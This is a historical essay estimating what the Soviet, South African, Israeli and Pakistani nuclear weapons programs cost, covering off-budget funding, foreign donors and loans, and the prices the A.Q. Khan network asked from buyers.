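Historians have no agreed ruble total for the Soviet atomic project up to the 1949 test. The Russian historian Artemov (2020), in *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта*, a study of why the project succeeded, writes that only the most general data exist. The best of these is the project's share of all capital investment in the Soviet economy, which was 3 percent in 1946–50 and 4 percent in the following five years.

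The five-year plan for 1946–50 called for about 250 billion rubles of investment, so 3 percent would be about 7.5 billion. That figure covers construction and equipment for the project's own sites. It omits wages and other running costs, as well as other ministries' investment in the factories that supplied the project, but it includes sixteen months of investment after the test. The omitted costs are probably larger than the investment after the test, so 7.5 billion rubles is more likely too low than too high as the cost of the first weapon.

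The total is missing partly because of secrecy, but also because the government never set a budget that anyone could later look up. Artemov (2019) reports in *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте*, an earlier article on how the project obtained its resources, that builders could start work without approved designs or cost estimates. The money came from a budget line called "special expenditures", whose size depended on actual need, and the finance ministry was told how much to set aside. The State Bank also opened a special line of credit for the organizations doing the work, and the loans were later paid off from the budget.

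Some of the cost stayed in other ministries' accounts. In September 1948 the project took over a half-built car plant in Novosibirsk for a uranium factory without consulting the automobile ministry, which had already spent 60 million rubles on it.

After the first test, the Soviet government drew up a plan for 1950–54 with a target of 153 bombs. It set investment at 20 billion rubles and raised this to 27 billion a year later. According to Artemov, actual spending was higher still, and the planners never calculated running costs. These figures are larger than the earlier ones because they cover the building of an arsenal. France's spending also rose after its first test.

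The archival figures also suggest that American intelligence underestimated Soviet nuclear investment. In an article for intelligence officers, Alan B. Smith put the total up to mid-1960 at 40 billion rubles. The archives indicate that the Soviet Union had invested more than 30 billion by the end of 1954, when it had about 150 warheads. That would leave less than 10 billion for the next five and a half years, though the arsenal had already grown to 660 warheads by 1957. Smith's colleagues used 1955 prices, and cuts in Soviet wholesale prices in the early 1950s may account for some of the difference.

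### Compared with the military budget

The announced Soviet defense budget was 66 billion rubles in 1948 and 79 billion in 1949. NZPA's *Soviet Budget* (1949), a New Zealand news agency report from Moscow, gave these sums in pounds. They are converted here at 21 rubles to the pound, which was close to the official rate and produces round numbers. Harrison's *The USSR State Budget under Late Stalinism (1945-55)* (1986) gives 82.9 billion rubles for 1950.

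The investment plan for 1950–54 averages 4 to 5.4 billion rubles a year, or about 5 to 6.5 percent of the 1950 defense budget. In the late 1940s the project's investment averaged perhaps 1.5 billion rubles a year, about 2 percent of defense spending. The Manhattan Project took less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war, but that figure covers all of the project's costs, so it isn't directly comparable with the Soviet percentages, which cover only investment.

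The atomic money was also probably not in the defense budget. TIME reported in the early 1950s that atomic development was listed under support of the government, along with the secret police. The economic historian Harrison puts spending on administration at only 13.8 billion rubles in 1950, which leaves little room for both. He also finds 42 billion rubles that the published accounts do not explain, equal to half the defense budget. The "special expenditures" could easily have been part of that sum. If so, it would be more accurate to add the atomic project to announced defense spending than to count it as a share of that spending.

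### Why a dollar figure is doubtful

Smith's average rate for building plants is 5 rubles to the dollar, which makes 7.5 billion rubles $1.5 billion. The Manhattan Project spent $1.38 billion on plant up to the end of 1945. The two figures look close, and they fit the rough estimates Artemov cites that the first bombs cost the two countries about the same.

The match could still be an accident. Smith's rate is for 1955 rubles, and the ruble's buying power changed several times before then. Harrison describes a currency reform in December 1947 and a reform of industrial prices in January 1949, which the government later reversed. The 1949 reform alone could make it look as if the Soviet Union was rearming. The finance minister attributed the rise in that year's military budget to higher wholesale prices after the state ended subsidies. Builders working on an atomic plant from 1947 to 1950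 would have paid several different sets of prices for steel.

No single conversion rate suits the whole project either, because Smith's rates varied widely with what the money bought. Prisoners also did much of the building, so the ruble cost of labor is a poor guide to what the same work would have cost elsewhere. TIME used the official exchange rate to convert 114 billion rubles of defense spending to $28 billion, but called the rate "meaningless."

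Artemov does not state the rate behind the claim that the two countries spent about the same. The claim may be right to within a factor of two, but the evidence does not support anything more precise.

### The Soviet workforce

Staff numbers give a measure of the Soviet program's size that doesn't depend on an exchange rate. During the war the Soviet effort involved about twenty physicists and a small staff, according to the Nuclear Museum. It grew rapidly after August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority and put Lavrenty Beria, his former secret police chief, in charge.

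Artemov reports that by the early 1950s the two government directorates that ran the project employed 145,000 people. Another 190,000 worked in uranium mines and mills in Eastern Europe. The interior ministry's construction arm, the project's main builder, had 260,000 prisoners, military builders and hired workers. The total of 595,000 excludes the staff of the supplying factories, for whom he has no exact count but estimates hundreds of thousands.

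David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history in English, reports a 1950 American intelligence estimate of 330,000 to 460,000 people, mostly miners. The directorates and the East European mines together come to 335,000, near the bottom of that range. The American analysts evidently counted far fewer builders than Artemov does.

The Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 employees. The Soviet total is almost five times as large, but the two are not fully comparable. The United States bought most of its wartime uranium ore from abroad, so those miners were not on its payroll, while the Soviet Union had to find and mine its own ore or take it from countries it occupied. The Soviet figures also date from after the first test, when the government was already building an arsenal.

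Bonuses for the scientists totaled about 0.2 percent of the investment estimate. In March 1946 the government gave people with clearance a list of prizes for specific achievements, including 1 million rubles for a proven bomb design. After the test it set aside 16.5 million rubles for bonuses, according to a declassified decree cited in Kozlov (2024), *Премирование за научные работы по специальным заданиям правительства*. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, and Yuli Khariton, the chief weapon designer, received 1 million each, more than a century's pay for an average worker.

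### What espionage saved

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, most importantly the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. They also reported what the Americans had spent, so Soviet leaders knew roughly how much a bomb would cost before they committed to building one.

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa opposed following the American example, arguing that a country copying its rivals could never catch up with them. Beria, Kurchatov and the other leaders thought that looking for a Soviet route would raise the risk of failure and delay the result indefinitely, and Stalin agreed. The first Soviet bomb therefore followed a design that the United States had already tested.

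Historians, including Holloway, usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1951 the US Congress's atomic energy committee thought spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least eighteen months.

The best evidence for the estimate comes from the Soviet project. While copying the American bomb, its designers also developed their own, which they tested in September 1951, two years after the copy. Without the American design, they might have had a bomb at about that date, or somewhat earlier if they had put all their effort into their own.

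The intelligence may have saved less time, because the project was probably waiting for plutonium rather than a design. Holloway stresses the shortage of uranium, which held back the first production reactor, and the bomb could not be ready before the reactor had made enough plutonium. A faster design would not have shortened that wait. Kurchatov reportedly thought that uranium ore captured in Germany had saved about a year by itself. However, the intelligence also covered reactors and plutonium processing, so it probably shortened some of the wait too.

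The shock of the 1949 test is weak evidence for the larger saving from espionage that some people have suggested. Raymond Franck writes in the foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study for the United States Air Force Academy, that American policy had assumed a Soviet bomb was about a decade away. But the forecasters had also underrated Soviet physics, which Shamberg shows was already strong before the war, and the resources Stalin was willing to commit. Shamberg calls the intelligence "very valuable" but gives the main credit to scientists and engineers.

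Several British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain began with better knowledge of the American bomb than any spy could pass on. The government decided to build its own in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, nearly six years later. The Soviet Union took four years after starting in earnest in August 1945. The Americans, with nobody to copy, took about three from the Army's takeover in 1942. Knowledge of the design doesn't determine how quickly a country builds a bomb. Britain spent less and gave the work a lower priority.

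The stolen papers described a bomb design that had already been tested, so Soviet scientists knew that one approach worked and did not have to explore others first. They still repeated many of the calculations and measurements, partly because Beria suspected that the papers might be a deception. The Soviet program therefore saved money on failed experiments but still had to pay for laboratories and staff.

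Outside bomb design, the project had many failures. Soviet engineers developed the technology for their main enrichment plant themselves. In September 1949, after the government had spent billions of rubles on it, the plant was not producing uranium of the required quality. Beria gave its managers three months to fix the problem and told them, in effect, to prepare for prison if they failed. The plant was exceeding its designed output by the end of 1950. Two factories competed to make its machines, and together they designed more than forty models by 1952, of which 17 went into production.

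Intelligence may even have encouraged some waste. Soviet leaders knew that the Americans had used several methods, and they decided to do the same, with one complex to make plutonium and two to enrich uranium by different processes. They expected the three to cost about the same to build but did not know what each would cost to run. The first stage of the third complex opened at the end of 1950 and proved so expensive to run that the government stopped enriching uranium there and gave the buildings to a bomb assembly factory. The United States had also stopped using that process on a large scale after the war.

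Espionage saved the least on plant construction, the largest expense. Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, and general research and development for another 4 percent. If stolen papers had replaced all of that work, the American bill would have fallen by less than 8 percent. Between 74 and 84 percent went to making fissile material, which a bomb design could not supply.

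The Soviet figures show the same imbalance. In 1946 the government approved 30 million rubles for the first buildings of its weapons laboratory, or 0.4 percent of the 7.5 billion ruble estimate, although the laboratory grew a great deal afterward. The Soviet Union had the American design but still needed a laboratory with people who could turn it into a working weapon.

Intelligence could have saved a large sum on plant construction if the Soviet leadership had trusted it enough to build only the plutonium complex. The first bomb used plutonium, and neither enrichment complex was producing usable material by the August 1949 test. Judging by the American figures, a plutonium-only program would have cost well under half as much. Stalin, like Groves, wanted insurance against failure, and he also wanted the enrichment plants for later bombs. Their cost before the test belongs in the program total,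 although in hindsight the first bomb did not need them.

### South Africa's declared cost

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that the country had built six of a planned seven nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. No other country has built its own nuclear arsenal and then given it up entirely.

F. W. de Klerk's government put the cost of South Africa's program at about 800 million rand. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later put it at about 680 million. Press reports converted the 800 million rand to about $250 million, and writers have often cited that figure as the cost of a small arsenal.

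That conversion uses the exchange rate of 1993, but South Africa spent most of the money before 1990, when the rand was worth more. The choice of year makes a large difference:

| Year whose exchange rate applies | Rand per dollar, roughly | Value of 800 million rand |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.78 | $1.0 billion |
| 1985 | 2.2 | $360 million |
| 1989 | 2.6 | $310 million |
| March 1993 | 3.2 | $250 million |

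A proper conversion would require annual spending figures, which the government did not publish. If the money was spread evenly over the 1980s, the total would be roughly $570 million in then-year dollars. In that case, the $250 million figure understates the declared cost by more than half, and the declared cost may itself leave out some spending.

The South African program had a small staff. David Albright, an American physicist who interviewed officials for *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb* (1994), reports that the site where the state arms company built the weapons opened in the early 1980s with about 100 people. About 40 of them worked directly on weapons, and about 20 built the devices. By 1989 the site had about 300 people, half of them in weapons work and the rest mostly guards and administrators. Officials said that about 1,000 people had taken part over the life of the program.

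The right American comparison for that site is Los Alamos, which had a couple of thousand people. The 300 people do not include the enrichment plant workers, who worked for the Atomic Energy Corporation and a predecessor, or the miners who supplied the uranium.

### What the declared cost may leave out

Critics mainly object that the figure leaves out most of the cost of enrichment. In 1970 South Africa announced that it was building a pilot enrichment plant, which it presented as a civil project. The plant later made the uranium for the bombs. A larger plant followed to make fuel for power stations. The government could assign as much or as little of the plants' cost to the weapons program as it liked, as with the shared plants in France's accounts.

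The official figure probably does include some of the enrichment cost. If the weapons site had an average of 200 staff for ten years, 800 million rand would come to 400,000 rand per person per year, several times what even a senior engineer earned in South Africa in the 1980s. Buildings and equipment would account for some of the rest, but a site of that size could hardly have spent the whole sum. The disagreement seems to be about how much of the pilot plant the government counted, and whether it counted the earlier research.

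Outside help is harder to price. South Africa's nuclear scientists trained in the United States and Europe, and in the 1960s the United States supplied the country's first research reactor for peaceful use. Some writers have alleged that foreign firms contributed to its enrichment technology, but South African officials have always described the process as their own. Cooperation with Israel helped the country's missile program, which had a separate budget. The six bombs were for aircraft the air force already had, so the declared cost includes almost nothing for delivery.

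An audit can no longer settle these questions, because de Klerk's government destroyed the program's technical and policy documents before it announced that the program had existed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that monitors nuclear material, then visited the sites and checked the uranium production records. They found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete. This is good evidence for the number of bombs, but the inspectors did not check the cost.

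People still cite South Africa as the low end of what nuclear weapons cost a state, with some justification, because its government gave a cost for weapons that had certainly existed. Taken at face value, its figure of 800 million rand for six bombs works out to about 133 million rand each, or $42 million at the 1993 exchange rate. The first four American devices cost an average of $5 billion each in 1996 prices. South Africa built only a handful of bombs, chose a simple design and never carried out a full nuclear test. It was in no great hurry, and a fault shut its pilot plant for well over a year around 1980.

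South Africa also had advantages that the declared cost doesn't show. It was one of the world's largest uranium producers, with cheap coal-fired electricity and a large chemical industry. A government without these would have to pay for substitutes. Even so, it took South Africa about eight years from announcing the pilot plant to produce its first highly enriched uranium, and roughly another decade to reach its sixth bomb. The $250 million is best read as the lowest price a government has claimed for an arsenal, and a newcomer that planned to spend that little would probably run short.

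## Memoirs and diplomatic records on how Israel and Pakistan paid for nuclear programs

South Africa's government published a cost figure, but Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and Pakistan has never disclosed what its weapons cost. Both governments also raised some of the money outside the state budget, so even their complete official accounts would not show the full cost. Most of the evidence comes from participants' memoirs and interviews, and from the files of foreign diplomats who were trying to find out about the programs.

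### The price of Dimona

Israel bought the core of its program from France. Shimon Peres, the senior official at the Defense Ministry under Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, arranged the sale, and the two countries signed the main agreement on 3 October 1957. France agreed to build a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides never put the terms for the plutonium plant in writing, so the written contract is an incomplete record of what Israel was paying for.

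The National Interest's *The Secret History of How Israel Built Nuclear Weapons* (2019) puts Israel's payment to France at $80 million to $100 million, or more, in 1960 dollars. That would be roughly $1 billion today, or around 2 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. The price was low partly because Israel pursued only one route to a bomb and hired French engineers who had already built similar plants at home.

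The payment to France covered only part of the cost of Israel's first weapon. It left out Israeli staff salaries, weapon design and the running of the site, and those expenses lasted for years. According to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025), Israel assembled its first devices on the eve of the June 1967 war, almost ten years after it signed the contract.

### Feinberg's donors

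Private donors abroad gave a large part of the money for Israel's program. The main organizer was Abraham Feinberg, a New York businessman who made a fortune in hosiery. In 1948 he rescued President Truman's election campaign with a $100,000 pledge, and he later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson unofficially.

In *The Bomb in the Basement*, the Israeli journalist Michael Karpin writes that some 25 millionaires gave about $40 million to Israel's nuclear program in a two-year campaign that began at the end of 1958 (quoted in The National Interest's *The Inside Story of How Israel Built Nuclear Weapons*). A Carnegie Endowment (2006) review of the book values the total at $250 million in 2006 prices. The donors were called "consecrators", and Karpin writes that Ben-Gurion thought of the project as holy.

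Peres gave nearly the same sum in his memoir *Battling for Peace*. He wrote that discreet fundraising brought in more than $40 million, half the cost of the reactor, and that he and Ben-Gurion raised most of it through personal appeals. Avner Cohen's *Israel and the Bomb*, the standard history of the program, relies on Peres for this figure.

The agreement between Karpin, Peres and Cohen is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three accounts may go back to Peres. Karpin relied heavily on interviews, and Washington Monthly lists Peres among the people he interviewed. The National Interest's *Did Germany Secretly Fund Israel's Nuclear Weapons?* interprets Peres's statement differently, as saying that the $40 million was the Israeli government's own money and covered only half of what the reactor needed. Both versions imply that the reactor cost about $80 million and that the state paid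 only half.

Feinberg's side of the story is hard to check. *Man in the Middle* (Rotenberg, 2021), an undergraduate thesis and the first political biography of Feinberg, found that he kept no diary and left no letters for historians. He gave only two long interviews about his work for Israel, and only one is public. Rotenberg had to use some of Feinberg's own stories without being able to confirm them. Jehuda Reinharz, a former president of Brandeis University who knew Feinberg, thought he avoided writing an autobiography because parts of it might damage Israel.

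If the $40 million is right, the donors covered 40 to 50 percent of a payment to France of $80 to $100 million. Their share of the whole program up to 1967 must have been smaller. If, for illustration, Israel spent another $10 million a year of its own for ten years, the donors' share would be about a fifth.

Karpin doubts that Ben-Gurion would have made the deal with France without being sure that Feinberg could raise the money. He also writes that Israel could never have paid for the reactor out of its own resources. The fundraising began a year after the contract, which weakens the first claim somewhat, though Ben-Gurion may have sounded out donors earlier. The second claim seems too strong. Israel's national output in 1960 was about $2.6 billion, so $100 million spread over five years would have been less than 1 percent of output a year. However, France wanted payment in foreign currency,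 and Israel had very little, so $40 million from abroad was worth more to the government than the same sum in Israeli pounds.

### Why the money stayed off the books

Ben-Gurion had at least two reasons to keep the money for the Dimona reactor out of the budget. One, according to The National Interest, was that he expected army officers to oppose the project if it drew on defense funds. Israel had fought a war in 1956, and generals who wanted tanks and aircraft would have seen the reactor as competing for the same money. Donations made only for Dimona did not reduce anyone else's budget.

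The other reason was secrecy, especially toward the United States. American officials identified the reactor only in late 1960, more than three years after the French agreement. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, a collection of declassified documents, shows that Israel's cover stories dismayed senior officials in Washington. The United States was giving Israel economic aid and had good reason to look at its finances, so a large unexplained budget item would have raised questions.

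In the same collection, an Israeli official recalls that people in the Treasury, then under Levi Eshkol, discussed the project. "Off the books" here seems to mean that the money was hidden from parliament and left out of the published accounts, but that a few ministers and officials knew about it.

Feinberg also led the 1961 effort to persuade Ben-Gurion to admit American inspectors to Dimona. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel then hid the reactor's purpose from the inspectors. The resulting diplomatic files are good evidence of what Washington knew and when, but not of who paid for the program.

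### The disputed West German loans

West Germany may have been a second, much larger foreign source of money. In 2015 the German newspaper *Die Welt* reported "with near certainty" that West Germany had helped to finance the Israeli program. In March 2026 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* published a longer version of the claim, which Daily Sabah's *Germany 'secretly financed' Israel's Dimona nuclear project* (2026) summarizes.

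Ben-Gurion and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, met in New York on 14 March 1960 and agreed on loans of $50 million a year for ten years, officially to develop the Negev. The first transfer came in December 1961. The money went through a state-owned development bank in Frankfurt, and the paperwork referred to unnamed developing countries. Transfers of 140 to 160 million marks a year continued until 1973 and totaled nearly 2 billion marks. *Haaretz* reports that a 1989 agreement effectively turned the loans into a grant.

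The evidence for the loans is much better than the evidence that they paid for Dimona. No official transcript of the 1960 meeting exists. The suspicion that the loans had a nuclear purpose rests partly on Ben-Gurion's remark to an Israeli newspaper that a confrontation with Adenauer's government would disrupt Israel's deterrent. Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defense minister, also claimed that Ben-Gurion had discussed nuclear weapons in Paris in 1961. Peres denied in 2015 that Germany had paid. *Die Welt* dismissed his denial on the grounds that secrecy is normal in such matters, which is true but doesn't show that Germany paid.

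Both governments had reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons to keep the loans secret, so the secrecy doesn't show what the loans were for. Ben-Gurion feared a political crisis at home if Israelis learned of close ties with Germany so soon after the Holocaust. Adenauer's government feared that Arab countries would recognize East Germany.

The timing and size of the loans suggest that they did not pay for the reactor itself. Israel signed the French contract four years before the first transfer and had finished the donor campaign by the time of that transfer. The promised $500 million was also at least five times the usual estimate of what Israel paid France. The loans could still have paid for later stages. France spent about $1.1 billion before its first test, so the whole Israeli effort could plausibly have cost several hundred million dollars.

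A more cautious reading is that the loans went into Israel's general funds and relieved the whole budget, including Dimona's. This would fit both Peres's denial and the belief in Bonn that Germany had a moral duty to help Israel survive. It would also make it impossible to determine how much of the German money paid for the bomb.

None of this shows what Israel spends on nuclear weapons now. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN, estimates that Israel spent $1.2 billion in 2025. ICAN calculates this as 5 percent of Israel's military spending, excluding the large increases caused by the recent wars. It describes 5 percent as an average for nuclear-armed states, but the percentages it lists for the other eight average 7.5, which would make the Israeli figure about $1.8 billion. It also cites a 2014 statement that 4.5 billion shekels, about 7 percent of military spending,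 went to "special means", which Cohen interprets as large secret projects such as nuclear weapons.

### Pakistan from 1972 to the tests

Pakistan already had a civil nuclear program when its government decided to build a bomb. According to figures cited by the economist Khan, Pakistan spent $67.5 million on nuclear work from 1960 to 1968 and budgeted another $83.3 million for a power station in Karachi. Its atomic energy commission had also sent hundreds of students abroad for training. No estimate of the weapons program's cost includes their education, although the program could not have started without them.

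In January 1972, Pakistan's new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, called together the country's senior scientists and told them to build a bomb. Weeks earlier, Pakistan had lost a war to India and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (Spector, 1984) reports that Bhutto also replaced the head of the atomic energy commission, who was said to oppose the idea.

Pakistan first tried to make plutonium. In October 1974 a French company signed a contract for a plant to extract it from used reactor fuel, at a cost of about $60 million. Under American pressure, France stopped work in August 1978, and the plant remained unfinished. Spector does not say how much Pakistan had paid by then. Pakistan also secretly began a smaller plant of the same kind.

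The second route, enriched uranium, supplied the first bombs. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied secret technical information while working for a Dutch engineering firm and later sold the technology to other countries. He took charge of the enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, in 1976. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Pakistani Nuclear Program* (2018) describes the laboratory as largely independent of the atomic energy commission. The army guarded the site and, after a coup in 1977, took over the whole program. Separate organizations pursued the two materials, as in the American and Soviet projects, and each needed its own staff and buildings.

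Pakistan probably built its first usable weapon between the early 1980s, when its scientists began testing devices without fissile material, and 1990, when the American president could no longer certify that it had no bomb. It held its first announced nuclear tests on 28 May 1998, less than three weeks after India's tests that month.

Bhutto did not think money was the main difficulty. In a testament written in 1978, while he was awaiting execution, he argued that if wealth were the only requirement, every oil exporter would have the bomb. He said a country needed "the infrastructure", by which he meant trained people and plants.

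### Libyan and Saudi money

Many accounts say that rich Muslim states paid for Pakistan's bomb. The evidence that they gave Pakistan general aid is strong, but it is weaker for claims that link their money more directly to the weapons.

The best-documented funding is ordinary aid to Pakistan in the 1970s, which was given for stated purposes that did not include nuclear work. Spector reports that five Arab countries and Iran gave Pakistan nearly $1 billion in grants and loans between 1973 and the middle of 1976. Libya provided $150 million in economic aid and nearly $200 million for military purchases in 1975 and 1976. Abu Dhabi paid $330 million for 32 fighter aircraft.

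There is also fairly good evidence that Saudi Arabia helped Pakistan after the 1998 tests by supplying oil on easy terms when other countries imposed sanctions. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who had worked in the military division that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, wrote in his history *Eating Grass* that generous Saudi support had enabled the program to continue. But Pakistan already had its weapons by then, and the oil supported the economy as a whole.

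The claim that Libya paid directly for the bomb is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Spector writes only that Bhutto and Muammar Gaddafi "are said to" have agreed in 1973 that Libya would finance Pakistan's acquisition of nuclear weapons. Journalists around 1980 described Libyan couriers carrying suitcases of cash. No signed agreement or record of payment has come to light, and estimates of the amount are guesses. Spector also reports that Libya supplied Pakistan with uranium outside international monitoring, which suggests that the two countries did cooperate on nuclear matters. American intelligence agencies were not convinced that Pakistan had promised Libya finished weapons in return, as was commonly believed.

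The weakest claim is that Saudi Arabia paid for the development of Pakistan's nuclear weapon in the 1970s and 1980s. Its best-known source is Mohammed al-Khilewi, a Saudi diplomat who sought asylum in the United States in 1994. Claiming to know important secrets could have helped his asylum case, and neither the Saudi nor the Pakistani government has confirmed his account.

Pakistan still relies heavily on Saudi money. In its 2025–26 budget, the government expected $6.46 billion of Saudi support, mostly deposits that help the central bank avoid default, according to Arab News (2025). That is several times any recent estimate of Pakistan's yearly nuclear spending. Pakistan has to keep most of the money in reserve and eventually repay it, so it should not be counted as nuclear finance.

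If any aid counts as support for the bomb, on the view that it frees money for it, the United States would be one of the largest supporters of Pakistan's nuclear program in the 1980s. It needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and in 1981 promised it about $3 billion over six years, even though American law was meant to stop the nuclear program.

### What a first Pakistani weapon cost

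No published estimate covers the cost of Pakistan's nuclear program only up to its first weapon. The four closest figures come from literature that the economist Khan reviewed, and they measure different things.

| Figure, in then-year dollars | Period | What it covers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million | Requested in February 1975 | Uranium processing, the Kahuta plant and weapon design | A plan, not actual spending |
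| $20–25 million a year | 1990 | A.Q. Khan's laboratory, by his own account | Leaves out everyone else's work |
| $3.2 billion | 32 years from the early 1970s | Nuclear weapons and missiles, by a Pakistani official's account | Runs past the 1998 tests |
| $12 billion | 1978–89 | Everything, including training and utilities, by Hari Sud's estimate | Too large for the economy |

Sud's figure of $12 billion covers almost the right years but is hard to believe. It averages $1 billion a year, which would have been more than 3 percent of Pakistan's average annual output of about $30 billion and about half as much as the armed forces received. Sud also assigns $5 billion to hardware between 1982 and 1989. If Pakistan had bought all of that abroad, it would have made up about a tenth of the country's imports and been difficult to hide.

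The official's figure of $3.2 billion is more plausible. The same official put the program at 7.8 percent of the defense budget. The total averages $100 million a year, and at that rate Pakistan would have spent about $1.8 billion from 1972 to 1990 and $2.6 billion by the 1998 tests. Both amounts are probably too high for a first weapon, because the $3.2 billion includes missiles, most of which Pakistan bought or developed later.

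A.Q. Khan's figure produces the lowest total. At $20 to $25 million a year from 1976 to 1990, his laboratory would have spent $280 to $350 million. He was proud of how cheaply he had worked and was a rival of the atomic energy commission, so he had reason to give a low number. But his claim does not contradict the $450 million request, because his figure covers one laboratory's yearly budget and the request covered building several new sites.

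A reasonable estimate of the cost of Pakistan's first weapon is $500 million to $1.8 billion in then-year dollars. The low end assumes that the 1975 plan and the French contract stayed close to budget, which large projects seldom do. The high end uses the official's average. A more exact estimate would require the accounts of the atomic energy commission, the Kahuta laboratory and the army.

### The yearly figures since

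The estimates of $2.2 billion for 2011 and about $2.5 billion a year cover Pakistan's spending once it had a large arsenal and several kinds of missile. The core cost of the program was $1.8 billion of the 2011 figure, which is about the same as the entire $450 million request of 1975 after adjusting for American inflation. A lower estimate, for 2009, assigns $300 million to weapons and $481 million to missiles, so most of that year's spending was also on delivery.

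The newest estimate, from ICAN, is $1.5 billion for 2025, up 18 percent. ICAN calculates this as 10 percent of Pakistan's military spending, citing a 2016 parliamentary report that put nuclear spending at 9.8 percent of the official military budget.

There are several reasons to think $1.5 billion is too high:

- ICAN's conversion implies about 240 rupees to the dollar, but Arab News gave a rate of 282 in June 2025. At that rate ICAN's 358 billion rupees is about $1.27 billion.
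- The 9.8 percent was a share of the official budget, and ICAN applies it to a larger total of 3.6 trillion rupees. Ten percent of the official 2025–26 defense budget, 2.55 trillion rupees, would be about $900 million.
- Pakistan and India fought a short conventional war in May 2025. ICAN removed the cost of conventional wars from its Israeli estimate but did not do so for Pakistan.

The 18 percent increase also just matches the increase in military spending, because ICAN kept the nuclear share at 10 percent, so it is not evidence that the nuclear program grew at that rate. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, estimate that Pakistan has about 170 warheads, the same number as in 2023.

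### How outside money distorts a total

Published totals are too low when off-budget money never reaches the treasury. If Feinberg's donors paid into a separate fund that paid France, the Israeli state accounts would show only about half the price of the reactor, and even a perfect audit of them would miss the rest. An estimate based on a share of the military budget would also be too low, because the donations were never in that budget.

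Estimators who add contributions to the cost of a program overstate the total. Israel's payment to France was $80 to $100 million, the donors gave $40 million and West Germany promised $500 million. Adding these gives more than $600 million, but the donors' money was already part of the payment to France, and the German loans may have gone on roads and housing. The same mistake is easy to make with Pakistan, where Arab loans entered the ordinary budget and some of that budget then went to Kahuta. Contributions are evidence of who paid, but the cost has to be calculated from what the program built and whom it employed.

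Memoirs are also biased. Peres had reason to emphasize help from private friends over help from the German government. A.Q. Khan wanted to look thrifty, and Pakistani officials preferred a modest total that would not alarm the countries lending them money. All of them knew more than any outside analyst, but none had to support their claims with financial records.

Some outside help has no published price. Pakistan received uranium from Libya, and China invited Pakistani scientists to Beijing and gave the program other assistance. The museum's history also repeats an American claim that China tested a Pakistani bomb in 1990. If China did, Pakistan got the result of a full nuclear test eight years before its own, and no estimate of Pakistan's spending would include the cost.

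## Prices asked and paid in the A.Q. Khan network

From the mid-1980s until 2003, A.Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, and a group of middlemen offered enrichment equipment, and in some cases bomb designs, to other governments. Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) names Iran, North Korea and Libya as the buyers. Several of the middlemen were Europeans who had supplied Pakistan's own program. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) described the group as a loose network without a rigid hierarchy. Its deals are the closest known thing to a market in nuclear weapons technology.

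| Buyer | Price asked | Sum reported paid | Origin of the figure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990 | About $150 million, including $5 million for a bomb design | Nothing | Iraqi files that UN inspectors found | Good for the terms, less certain that Khan approved them |
| Iran, around 1991 | Hundreds of millions for a warhead or its plans | Nothing | Iranian dissidents | Low |
| Iran, 1994–95 | Unknown | About $3 million | A middleman's statement to police | One witness, but the date fits other evidence |
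| North Korea, 1990s | Unknown | Missiles, in exchange for technology | Historical accounts | Fair for the exchange, no use as a price |
| Libya, to 2003 | Unknown | About $100 million | American officials | Fair for the rough size |

These prices are poor evidence of what the goods cost to make. Pakistan had already paid to develop the technology, so the network could copy drawings for almost nothing, and buyers had few other suppliers. The prices also leave out the buyer's own buildings, staff and years of work, and the losses if other governments find out.

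It is also unclear whether Khan or the Pakistani state set these prices. In a televised confession in February 2004, Khan said he had acted for personal gain and without the state's approval. In 2011 he told *Der Spiegel* that he had taken sole blame because Pakistan's political leaders asked him to. Sethi (2017) argues in *Nuclear Proliferation from Pakistan* that the army must have known, and quotes a former army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, who called such sales a good way to pay off the national debt. Sethi writes for an Indian defense institute, which may bias the account, but Pakistan's government did advertise nuclear goods in national newspapers in 2000. If the state was the seller, it may have accepted a low price for political reasons.

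### The offer to Iraq

The most detailed price list is for a sale that never took place. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraq's intelligence service passed the country's nuclear weapons program a one-page offer titled "Project A.B.", for atomic bomb. UN inspectors found it in 1995 among documents on a farm outside Baghdad, and Scott Ritter, a former inspector, published the text in Truthdig in 2010. According to the offer, Pakistan had needed ten years and $300 million to get its bomb, and Iraq could have one in about three years for about $150 million. The sellers wanted $5 million for the design and a 10 percent commission on anything they bought for Iraq, and they offered technical advice for free.

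If the sellers had handled all the purchasing, their commission would have been about $13 million and their total income about $18 million. The other $132 million would have gone to manufacturers. The $5 million for the design was only 3 percent of the price, close to Los Alamos's share of the Manhattan Project, although it was for a copy of existing work.

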